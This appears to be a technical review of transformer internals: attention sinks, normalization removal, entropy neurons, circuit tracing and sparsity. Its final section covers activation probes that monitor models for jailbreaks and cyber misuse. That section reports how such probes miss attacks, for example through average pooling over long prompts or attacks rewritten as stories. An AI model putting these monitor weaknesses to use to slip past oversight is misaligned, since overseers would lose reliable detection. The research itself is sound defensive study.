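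In the same study, changing the training task had a much larger effect. When the ungated model was trained to predict only the final answer instead of every token, first-token attention fell to 4.9%, and the model retrieved answers about as well as before. This fits the no-op account, because the heads then had far fewer positions at which an unwanted update would raise the loss.

### Released models and the older head counts

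Models that limit some layers to a window of recent tokens particularly need an off switch, because the first token soon leaves the window and can't serve as a sink. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a learned sink term for each head, following GPT-OSS, and reports that it let a model with many windowed layers match or beat one without any. *InfiX-V1* (2026) uses the same term but reports that windowed layers still lowered performance until the developers added more key and value heads. It reports no obvious further gain from gates.

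StepFun chose headwise gates for a 196-billion-parameter model, described in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026). In a test on a 100-billion-parameter model, headwise gates averaged 64.4 on six benchmarks, compared with 62.5 for a learned sink. Fu and colleagues found no such advantage in 2-billion-parameter models, which averaged 46.3 with gates, 46.4 with learned sinks and 45.5 with ordinary attention. *Motif 3* (2026) describes an elementwise gate. Fu and colleagues also list Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 as gated models and DeepSeek-V4 as a model with learned sinks, although its first token still receives substantial attention.

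The older sink rates do not apply to models such as GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next, which have weak sinks or none. Qiu and colleagues (2026) report that neither model has massive activations, but that both still have coordinates that are unusually large at almost every token, which they link to normalization.

Both models still use their heads very unevenly, however, so quiet heads remain. In Fu and colleagues' training runs, this imbalance appeared earliest in the gated models. Adding a penalty for uneven head use lowered the loss of their 2-billion-parameter model with ordinary attention by 0.0045 bits per byte of text, about four times as much as adding gates did. Some quiet heads therefore seem to be capacity that training left unused, and adding a gate isn't enough to make the model use it.

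A new count for these models would have to measure each head's output after the gate, not just the gate's value, because a model can make up for a gate of 0.1 with an output matrix ten times as large. The estimate that a model can do without about 12% of its heads on exam questions also needs to be repeated on these models, since Sandoval-Segura and colleagues obtained it from Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 models, which have no built-in off switch. In some new models, such a count would cover only a minority of the layers. Kimi K3, for example, has gated softmax attention in 24 of its 93 layers, and the other 69 use linear attention, which has no softmax weights to count.

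## What normalization does and what happens when it is removed

Researchers can count heads and neurons one at a time, but normalization acts on the sum of everything they write. It also has almost no parameters, only 0.003% of those in Llama-3.1-8B. Yet it ties the effect of every component to the size of all the others. Let $c_1,\dots,c_n$ be the vectors that the embedding, heads and MLP blocks have added to the residual stream, and let $u_t$ be the unembedding vector for token *t*. Apart from constants, the token's logit is

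$$\text{logit}_t=\frac{u_t\cdot(c_1+c_2+\dots+c_n)}{s(c_1+c_2+\dots+c_n)}$$

where *s* is the scale that the final normalization divides by. A head that writes a large vector usually increases *s*, which shrinks every other component's contribution to the logits.

Zero ablation can't measure what this division does, because setting a normalization step's output to zero also removes the input to the block that follows it. A fairer test keeps the step but stops it from adapting to each token.

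### Dividing by a fixed number

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, ran this test on the four GPT-2 models, which have 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They kept LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean, μ, but replaced each token's own standard deviation with a fixed number, the average over a batch of text:

$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma_{\text{avg}}}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

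Removing every LayerNorm at once broke the models beyond repair, so the researchers removed them one at a time while fine-tuning on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They started with the LayerNorms before the MLPs, from the first layer to the last, then removed those that feed queries and keys, then those that feed values, and finally the one before the unembedding. In GPT-2 Small, the first removal came at step 20 and the last at step 104, and fine-tuning ended at step 300, after about 157 million tokens. An extra penalty pushed the final vectors of different tokens toward similar standard deviations.

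The control models had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm. The last column uses The Pile, a more varied text collection, excluding sequences with characters that never occur in OpenWebText.

| Model | Control, OpenWebText loss | Without LayerNorm | Difference | Difference on filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | +0.067 | +0.065 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | +0.025 | +0.063 |
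| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | +0.014 | +0.009 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | +0.025 | +0.017 |

On OpenWebText, these differences correspond to 7% higher perplexity for GPT-2 Small and 1.5% to 2.6% for the others. Without a control, removing LayerNorm would seem to have improved GPT-2 Small, because the original model had a loss of 3.101. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap.

On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL's average loss without LayerNorm was 130.2, compared with 2.47 for the control. Three texts out of 10,000 caused almost all of the increase. In each, the loss began to rise when a line break was followed by a tab, a form feed or another line break, in combinations that the fine-tuning data did not contain. It then reached as high as several million on single tokens. The median loss was only 1.09, compared with 1.01 for the original model.

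The final LayerNorm would have prevented losses this large. A loss of a million means that the highest logit exceeds the correct token's logit by about a million. LayerNorm limits the length of the vector that reaches the unembedding, so the gap between any two logits can't exceed a bound set by the weights. Average loss on ordinary text barely reflects this protection, because such large gaps seldom occur there even without the final LayerNorm.

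### The final normalization has a separate job

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, phased normalization out gradually instead of removing it step by step. Their TaperNorm layer mixes RMSNorm with a fixed rescaling:

$$g\,\frac{h}{r(h)}\odot\gamma+(1-g)\,c\,h\odot\tilde\gamma$$

Here *r*(*h*) is the root mean square of the vector's entries, and *c* is a constant that makes the two halves match as closely as possible when the phase-out begins. The gate *g* then falls smoothly from 1 to 0 in all the chosen layers at once.

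The researchers trained models with 1 to 30 million parameters from scratch on simple children's stories. Phasing out every normalization step except the last raised the loss by 0.7% to 1.5%. Phasing out the last one as well raised it by 0.8% to 1.8%, but they had to add a penalty that held the size of the final vector near a fixed target, because the logits grew rapidly without it.

The logits grow because, without a final normalization, a model can reduce its loss by making its final vector longer. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 2 and the only other token has a logit of 0, which gives the correct token a probability of 88%. Doubling the vector's length changes the logits to 4 and 0 and raises the probability to 98%, although the model has learned nothing more about the text. With a final normalization, doubling the length does not change the logits. Kanavalau and colleagues prove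 that, without it, lengthening the vector lowers the loss whenever the correct token already has the highest logit, an effect they call logit chasing.

They also fine-tuned the GPT-2 models. When they kept the final LayerNorm, the loss on OpenWebText was 0.004 to 0.046 higher than in Baroni and colleagues' controls. GPT-2 XL's average loss on the unfiltered Pile was 2.53 with the final LayerNorm and 2.65 without any, so normalization can be removed without causing the failure that produced the average of 130.2. The fixed target for the vector's size may have prevented the failure, but they did not test this separately.

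Normalization takes up much more of a model's running time than of its parameters. Removing the internal steps from the 30-million-parameter model and folding the fixed rescaling into the weights made text generation 15% to 18% faster, so the internal steps had taken about 13% to 15% of the time. The share is probably smaller in large models, where matrix multiplication takes up more of the time.

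*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) extends the result to a GPT-2-sized model that uses sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can give tokens a weight of exactly zero. Replacing all 25 normalization steps raised the loss by only 0.0087. But the baseline is the model before 1.3 billion tokens of further training, so the true increase may be larger.

### Training without normalization from the start

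At larger scale, the main evidence comes from models that never had normalization. When Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, plotted LayerNorm's outputs against its inputs in trained vision and speech models, the deeper layers often showed an S-shaped curve. About 99% of the values were on the straight middle part, and LayerNorm squashed the extreme ones. They copied this shape with Dynamic Tanh (DyT):

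$$\mathrm{DyT}(x)=\gamma\odot\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$$

The learned number α is the same for every token, and DyT handles each entry separately, so a large value in one entry no longer shrinks the rest. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama models with DyT at 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, using 200 billion tokens for each. Training loss was 0.01 higher than with RMSNorm for the two smaller models and the same for the two larger ones. Average scores on 15 benchmarks were identical. The researchers did have to tune the starting value of α and add a scaling parameter after the embedding.

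DyT still limits extreme values, and training seems to need some such limit. In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried many replacements for LayerNorm in a vision transformer. The model failed to train with a plain linear function. Clipping that function to a fixed range gave 82.0% to 82.2% accuracy, close to LayerNorm's 82.3%. Their best function, an S-shaped curve called Derf, matched LayerNorm's validation loss of 2.94 in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the only language model they tested.

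In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) found that DyT did much more harm in some settings. In a 64-million-parameter model, DyT lowered the validation loss by 27% with 1 million tokens of training text, where it limited overfitting, but raised it by 19% with 118 million tokens. With the larger amount of text, it also raised the loss of a 3.78-billion-parameter model by 28%. Two of six Llama-style runs failed to train. These models had fewer than two tokens of training text per parameter, while Zhu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model had almost 29, so Verma's results don't directly contradict theirs, but they do show that DyT isn't always a safe substitute.

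Attention sinks weaken without normalization but don't disappear, even though RMSNorm helps create them in ordinary Llama models. When Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's vector fell from about 3,600 to between 300 and 500, but the sink rate fell only from 55% to 45%. Owen and colleagues found smaller massive activations and weaker sinks in a one-billion-parameter Llama model that used DyT instead of normalization.

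### Neurons that act through normalization

Some neurons in the last layer depend on normalization for most of their effect. One is the GPT-2 Medium neuron with unusually large weights that Gurnee and colleagues found to lower the model's confidence. They call it an entropy neuron because entropy measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are. They also found a neuron in the previous layer that writes in nearly the opposite direction and makes the model more confident.

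*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how entropy neurons can write large vectors that barely affect the logits directly. GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix maps a 768-entry vector to 50,257 logits, but the vector's components along about a dozen directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on the matrix's output. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively in these directions, so they affect the logits mainly by lengthening the final vector.

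For example, suppose the final vector has length 10 and gives two tokens logits of 2 and 0. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 17.3 at a right angle to it, in a direction the unembedding ignores. The total length becomes $\sqrt{10^2+17.3^2}\approx 20$, so normalization divides by twice as much and the logits fall to 1 and 0. The first token still ranks first, but its probability drops from 88% to 73%. This raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.31 if the first token is correct, but lowers it by more, from 2.13 to 1.31, if the second is correct.

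Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by setting neurons to their average activation, first with the scale of the final normalization free to change and then with it frozen. For 100 random last-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small, freezing the scale made no significant difference to the effect. For six entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part of the effect, sometimes most of it. They also found entropy neurons in several other models, including LLaMA2 7B. The share of the effect that passes through normalization is around 80% in some models but 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

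The activity of entropy neurons depends on the text. When a passage repeats, GPT-2 Small assigns very high probability to its next-token prediction, and one entropy neuron becomes more active and counteracts this. Limiting the neuron's activation to its earlier average reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. Forcing induction heads, which detect the repetition, to attend only to the first token made the neuron less active. The neuron therefore does task computation, and it affects the output through normalization, which is infrastructure.

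When Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm, the entropy neurons kept their large weights but lost their effect. In the original GPT-2 Medium, setting the top three to their average activation lowered entropy by more than 3%. In the version without LayerNorm, it had no measurable effect. That version was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86. In GPT-2 Small, disabling the top three in the control model reproduced the entropy of the version without LayerNorm, but the losses still differed by about 0.06, so losing these neurons explains only part of the damage. Removing LayerNorm changed GPT-2 XL's entropy much less, from 2.40 to 2.38.

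### An error in measuring what heads do

Normalization also distorts direct logit attribution, a standard way of measuring a head's contribution. This method multiplies the head's output by the unembedding matrix and divides by the normalization scale from the original run. It treats that scale as fixed, although removing the head would change it.

Suppose a head contributes 2 to the numerator of the correct token's logit, all other components contribute 18, and the scale is 2. The logit is 10, and direct logit attribution estimates the head's effect as 2/2 = 1. If removing the head reduces the scale to 1.9, the logit becomes 18/1.9 ≈ 9.47, so the head's true direct effect is 0.53, about half of the estimate. Final normalization contributes to self-repair in this way, because the smaller scale offsets part of the loss from removing the head.

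Baroni and colleagues compared direct logit attribution with the actual direct effect for every head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 texts. The average error was 49% of the average direct effect in the original model, 58% in the fine-tuned control and zero in the model without LayerNorm. They measured only the correct token's logit. The error could be smaller for the difference between two tokens' logits, because rescaling also changes the part that all logits share, which doesn't affect predictions. Still, a ranking of heads by direct logit attribution may be unreliable, and the method would miss most of what an entropy neuron does.

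Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate. This method uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation, and most of its error probably comes from other non-linear parts of the network.

### Does a trained model still need normalization?

The evidence suggests that normalization matters more for training than for running a finished model. Chen and colleagues could not train a vision transformer with a plain linear replacement for normalization, but Baroni and colleagues switched trained GPT-2 models to one with little increase in average loss. The comparison is imperfect because the models do different tasks. Baroni and colleagues also cite toy language models that trained from scratch without normalization, though they expect this to work only at small scale.

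Their conclusion that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling" is too strong. The original models depended on it, since removing every LayerNorm at once broke them. Fine-tuning adjusted the remaining weights to do part of its job. The first token's vector shrank to about the size of the others, so a single fixed divisor could work for all of them. As with retraining after pruning, recovering performance doesn't show that the removed part was unused in the original model.

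The removal experiments also cover only small or old models. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters. The DyT models are far larger, but they replace normalization with another non-linear function, so they don't show whether a fixed rescaling would be enough. Massive activations could make removal harder in newer models. A token with massive activations can have a root mean square more than 20 times that of an ordinary token, so no single divisor suits both. Gated models without massive activations may be easier to convert, but none of these studies converted one.

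## Tracing how much of the network one prediction uses

Tracing starts from one prediction and works back through the computation to the parts that produced it, whereas pruning starts from the model's parts and tests which ones it can lose. Published results range from about 30% of the network's connections for a single next-token prediction to nine connections for closing a quotation mark.

### The graph behind one prediction

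*Sparse or Dense?* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) treats one run of a model as a graph whose nodes are the tokens' vectors at each stage of the residual stream. Each vector is a sum, and each term in that sum is an edge. A residual edge carries a token's previous vector forward, an MLP edge adds an MLP block's output, and an attention edge adds one head's contribution from one token.

To find the edges that matter, the method starts at the last token's final vector and works backwards. It scores each incoming edge by its L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the vector it carries. If the score is at least a threshold τ, the method keeps the edge and repeats the procedure at the node the edge came from. The kept edges form the trace. The researchers then set all other edges to zero and compare the new prediction *Q* with the full model's prediction *P*, using the total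 variation distance:

$$\delta=\frac12\sum_{v}|P(v)-Q(v)|$$

Suppose the full model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the trace gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The probabilities differ by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The distance is half the sum of these differences, or 0.2, and the first word is still the top choice.

Lowering τ keeps more edges and usually reduces the error. Computation density is the area under the curve of error against the share of edges kept. Here are two invented texts, with the error measured at four points:

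| Edges kept | 0% | 30% | 60% | 100% | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on text A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Error on text B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.18 |

Each strip's area is its width times its average error, so the total area for text A is 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.42. This doesn't mean the model used 42% of its edges. The result also depends on the fractions of edges at which one measures the error. If text B's error had already dropped to 0.15 with 1% of the edges, adding that point would lower its density from 0.18 to 0.07.

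### The first answer was "mostly dense"

Kervadec and colleagues applied this to 13 base models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, using 5,000 Wikipedia fragments of about 20 words and 15 thresholds. The error fell roughly in a straight line as the trace grew, and at no point did a small trace suddenly become good enough. In OLMo2-7B, a trace with 30% of the edges only just recovered the full model's most likely next token. They concluded that language models generally compute densely.

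Density varied a lot between texts, and texts with high density in one model tended to have high density in the others, with an average correlation of 0.48. In text that the models generated themselves, rarer words had higher density. More context lowered density in three of the five models tested. Density was slightly higher when a model's prediction was less certain, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.28.

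### A better search found a much smaller core

The researchers warned that a better way of choosing edges might lower these densities. Their May 2026 follow-up, *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, confirmed this. It divides each edge's norm by the total norm of all edges into the same node, then repeatedly adds the highest-scoring reachable edge until the trace reaches the desired size.

This probably helps because vectors tend to grow with depth. An edge with a norm of 5 supplies a quarter of the input to a node whose incoming norms total 20, but only 0.25% if they total 2,000, and a single threshold would either keep both edges or drop both.

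With the new rule, the error in ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters fell steeply as the trace grew from 0.01% to 1% of the edges. About 0.1% of the edges recovered the most likely token, and 1% recovered the top 40% to 60% of the probability. Recovering more than that took about ten times as many edges. OLMo2-7B was in both studies, so the choice of models can't explain the drop from 30% to roughly 0.1%. The January result is best read as an upper bound that a better search has since lowered.

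However, a trace with 0.1% of the edges involves far more than 0.1% of the model's parameters, because it includes a much larger share of the MLP edges, each of which stands for a whole block with thousands of neurons. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads and a text of 100 tokens, the paper counts 5,022,103 edges. Only 3,101 of them are MLP edges, and about 99.8% are attention edges. In Qwen3-14B, the smallest trace that recovered the top token was about 30% residual edges, 20% MLP edges and 50% attention edges. With the same mix, a 0.1% trace of the example graph would contain about 1,000 MLP edges, nearly a third of all the MLP edges, but only one in 2,000 attention edges. For a 50-token text, closer to those in the study, it would contain about a sixth of the MLP edges.

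The small core was similar from text to text. In Qwen3-14B, a fifth of the components accounted for 80% of its edges, and about 80% of the edges were in the first half of the network. This similarity could be a sign of infrastructure, but a head that appears in every trace may still carry different information each time.

Small traces may also do well partly because they default to common words. Predictions of frequent words needed fewer edges in every model family, and Kervadec and colleagues suggest that sparse traces capture little more than shallow statistics such as word frequency. If so, a trace may reproduce the prediction "the" without recovering the computation that led the full model to choose it.

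### Circuits for single tasks

A circuit is a set of parts that is sufficient for one narrow behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. After "The secretaries near the cars", for instance, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They estimated each neuron's effect on the gap between the logits of the two verb forms, kept the neurons with the largest effects, and replaced the activations of the others with their averages.

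About 200 neurons reproduced nearly the whole gap, and ablating only those neurons removed nearly all of it. The study counts a neuron separately at each token, so a six-token prompt has about 2.75 million candidates, and these 200 are about 0.007% of them.

The circuit was of similar size for a question that takes two steps. When the chat version of the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, 257 neurons each accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined logits of its top five answers. Arora and colleagues sorted 23 of these neurons into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states.

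These counts leave out most infrastructure by design. The attention heads keep running, and every removed neuron still contributes its average. In the Dallas experiment, the researchers also excluded 12 neurons by hand because they were always active, appeared in the circuits for every dataset, and did not seem to carry information about the task. A circuit of 200 neurons is therefore an estimate of the task-specific MLP computation, given that everything else keeps working.

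Attention circuits can become much smaller if the model is fine-tuned to use fewer attention edges. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) gave every attention edge an on-off switch and fine-tuned two models with a penalty on switches that were on. GPT-2 kept only 0.22% of its attention edges, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits for specific tasks then needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer edges.

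The switches also let a head write nothing without needing an attention sink. A head in GPT-2 can form 2,080 edges on a 64-token text. If the 0.22% is a share of these edges, the average head keeps fewer than five and writes nothing at more than 90% of positions. As with other retraining results, the original model may have relied on more of its attention edges than the retrained model does.

### Models trained with very few weights

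In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models from scratch on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible continuations.

For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. They set everything outside the circuit to its average value. At any task loss, the circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as circuits in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss.

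One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where each node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a read or write of one residual-stream coordinate. One neuron in an early MLP detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value.

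Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages a signal for open brackets over the text. A second head compares this average with a learned sink term and writes "nested" only if the average is high enough. Here the sink sets the threshold for the answer, so it is part of the task computation. The mechanism implies that a very long list should dilute the average and make the model leave out the second bracket, and tests confirmed this.

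These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as ordinary models of similar ability. When the total number of parameters stays the same, setting more of them to zero gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable. Their results show that simple behaviours can run on very small circuits, but not that ordinary models implement them that way.

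Even in a weight-sparse model, a small circuit that performs a task may not be the one the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the main results on short stories and then ran the circuit search on a nonsense task, where the correct answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned this task, but the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. The circuit for the sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes.

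Drori also found circuits that generalized differently from the full model. One task was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The search used only sentences in which the two names had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many circuits did this and failed when both names had the same gender. On those sentences, the full model gave the right answer an average probability of 81%.

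The final LayerNorm explains part of the problem. It magnifies whatever is left after pruning, much as it does in self-repair, so a few nodes that each push slightly towards the right answer can appear sufficient. When Drori held the LayerNorm scales at their original values, it took much larger circuits to reach the same task loss. Most of these experiments replaced removed parts with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, so the criticism may apply less strongly to the OpenAI circuits. Drori noticed that many important nodes missing from the circuits seemed to act like constant biases that keep activations in their normal range, which would make them infrastructure.

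### Connections that are by-products of crowding

Some of a network's connections may serve no purpose. The model has to represent far more tokens and features than the residual stream has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. A connection the model needs can then create others that it doesn't. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) calls a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

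One study examined a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters, whose residual vectors had only 256 entries for a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It replaced the model's MLP with 4,096 features that are easier to interpret and wrote out every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and output logits. This gave about 331 million "virtual weights", each calculated by multiplying the model's actual matrices.

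The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct connection from "IN" to any output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

Turner and colleagues gave each virtual weight two scores. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove the weight. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the predicted probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight *w* that leads to the logit of token *j*, it is

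$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

where *s* is the activity of the weight's source and $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token *j*. Suppose the source has an activity of 1. A weight of 4 towards a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores 0.0008, while a weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.105. The smaller weight is about 130 times as effective, because the rest of the model has already ruled out the other token.

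Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, 12.7% had no effect, and the remaining 40% or so were harmful on average, though many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The total harm from the harmful weights was about 8% of the total benefit from the helpful ones.

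About 2.4% of the 331 million weights provided 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% provided 99%. But 2.4% is about 8 million weights, almost three times the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues therefore still consider the model dense when described this way, and they suspect that a better choice of features would make it sparser.

The network doesn't depend on interference weights, so they are not infrastructure. But they can't simply be deleted, because each real parameter contributes to many virtual weights, some helpful and some harmful. The finding that 70% of virtual weights are dispensable therefore doesn't mean that 70% of parameters are. The finding also comes from a tiny model without normalization, and the share could be quite different in a large model.

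### Why "dense" and "prunable" results disagree

The studies set different tests, count different units and replace the missing parts differently.

| Model | What the remaining parts must reproduce | Replacement for the rest | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B, January method | The most likely token | Zero | About 30% of edges |
| Ten models, May method | The most likely token | Zero | About 0.1% of edges |
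| Ten models, May method | The top 40–60% of the probability | Zero | About 1% of edges |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The gap between two verb forms | Average | About 200 neurons |
| Weight-sparse model | The right quotation mark | Average | 9 edges |
| One-layer model | Its loss, to within 0.01 | Zero | 30% of virtual weights |

Reproducing the whole distribution is much harder than keeping the same top answer. In the three-word example above, the trace moved a fifth of the probability to the least likely word without changing the top choice. The multiple-choice tests in most pruning studies check only the top answer, so a model can look highly prunable on them but dense when measured by total variation distance.

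Scoring edges by size also tends to count infrastructure as important. The residual edges that carry the first token's massive activation score highly on every text, although their content hardly changes. Dividing each edge's size by the total flowing into its node doesn't solve this, because these edges supply nearly all of that total. The model may well depend on these edges, but their presence in a trace is weak evidence of how much task computation a prediction used.

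Scoring edges by size can also miss important ones, since a small vector in the right direction can determine the answer. Arora and colleagues compared methods for finding circuits on a standard benchmark where lower scores are better. Information flow routes, the method that Kervadec and colleagues adapted, scored 0.59, compared with 0.74 for random selection and 0.08 for the best gradient-based methods. The benchmarked version scores edges by similarity, but Kervadec and colleagues found that size worked better for their purpose, so the benchmark doesn't test their method directly. Neither similarity nor size measures how removing an edge changes the prediction, and a method that measured this might find smaller traces.

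Zero ablation raises the estimates and mean ablation lowers them. Traces have to include infrastructure because zero ablation removes constant contributions, while circuits tested with mean ablation can leave it out. Measuring the same traces with both replacements would show how much of their size comes from constants, but Kervadec and colleagues left mean ablation to future work because averages are technically difficult to apply to millions of separate edges.

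## What this means for monitors that read activations

Ablation and tracing take many extra runs of a model, which makes them impractical for checking every conversation as it happens. An activation probe is far cheaper because it reads numbers the model has already computed. The simplest kind is a linear classifier on the residual stream. It multiplies a token's vector *x* by a learned weight vector *w*, adds a constant *b*, and turns the result into a probability with the sigmoid function:

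$$p=\sigma(w^\top x+b)$$

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested linear probes for detecting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. The probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size and needed almost no extra computation. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring.

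The residual stream contains everything the heads and MLPs have written, including infrastructure, so a probe's score can reflect massive activations as well as the content of the text. The size of this effect depends on which layer and tokens the probe reads, and on its pooling method, which combines the tokens into one score.

### Pooling matters more than where the probe reads

A probe can read only the last token, average the scores of all tokens, take the highest score, or learn how much weight to give each token (attention pooling). *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compared several of these options in 20 domains, on texts of at most 512 tokens. It measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

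| What the probe reads | Pooling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Last token | 0.952 |
| Residual stream | Average over the response | 0.932 |
| Residual stream | Highest score | 0.885 |
| Residual stream | Average over all tokens | 0.853 |
| Attention block's output | Last token | 0.956 |
| MLP block's output | Last token | 0.951 |

Reading an attention or MLP block's output instead of the residual stream made no clear difference, but the pooling method did. The best method depends on the task. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) tried several layers and pooling methods on five models. Taking the highest score over single tokens or 16-token windows worked best on all five. A security flaw can be anywhere in the code, which may be why reading the last token did not work best.

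### Error rates of probes built for deployed models

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained all but one of the probes discussed below only on shorter texts, and tested all of them on very long prompts, in which a harmful request might come before, after or between large amounts of code.

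| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention pooling | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention pooling, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention pooling in 10-token windows, highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

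Averaging token scores fails on long prompts because harmless tokens outnumber the harmful ones. Suppose each harmful token scores 5 and every other token scores −1. A 200-token prompt with 100 harmful tokens averages 2, but a 100,000-token prompt with the same 100 harmful tokens averages −0.99. Training on long prompts fixed the problem but took 22 times the resources. Pooling scores within windows worked nearly as well without training on long prompts, and Kramár and colleagues chose that design for further experiments. The design still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

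*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's linear probe, which can read several layers at once. The probe averages its scores over a sliding window so that one token with a spuriously high activation cannot flag a whole exchange. It screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines the probe with a separate classifier. The full system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, though the first stage alone can flag more.

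In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for Reflection AI's Beam model. The probe carries a memory from token to token, and they set its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. On test data, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.4% of harmless conversations. At similar false-alarm rates, a probe without memory caught 83.3% of harmful passages and one with attention pooling caught 88.4%.

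Error rates changed on other kinds of input. With the same threshold, the Beam probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. The probe was trained mostly on long conversations. On short, isolated requests, it caught 78.7% of harmful ones and flagged 5.7% of harmless ones.

### How one token can swamp an average

Oskin found that at layer 2 of Mistral-7B, the BOS token's residual vector was 614 times as long as the median token's. Suppose a monitor averages this vector with 99 others of the median length, taken as 1. The table shows how much BOS and the other tokens contribute to the length of the average.

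| Treatment | BOS | Other 99, if they point in unrelated directions | Other 99, if they all point the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 6.14 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Rescale every vector to length 1 first | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Exclude BOS | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

In the plain average, BOS contributes at least six times as much as all the other tokens together, and about 60 times as much if their directions are unrelated. Excluding BOS may not be enough, because the first line break in Oskin's texts had a vector 712 times as long as the median, though later line breaks were ordinary. Rescaling handles both tokens without the need to identify which ones are extreme. The ratio should be smaller in the middle layers, where ordinary vectors are longer.

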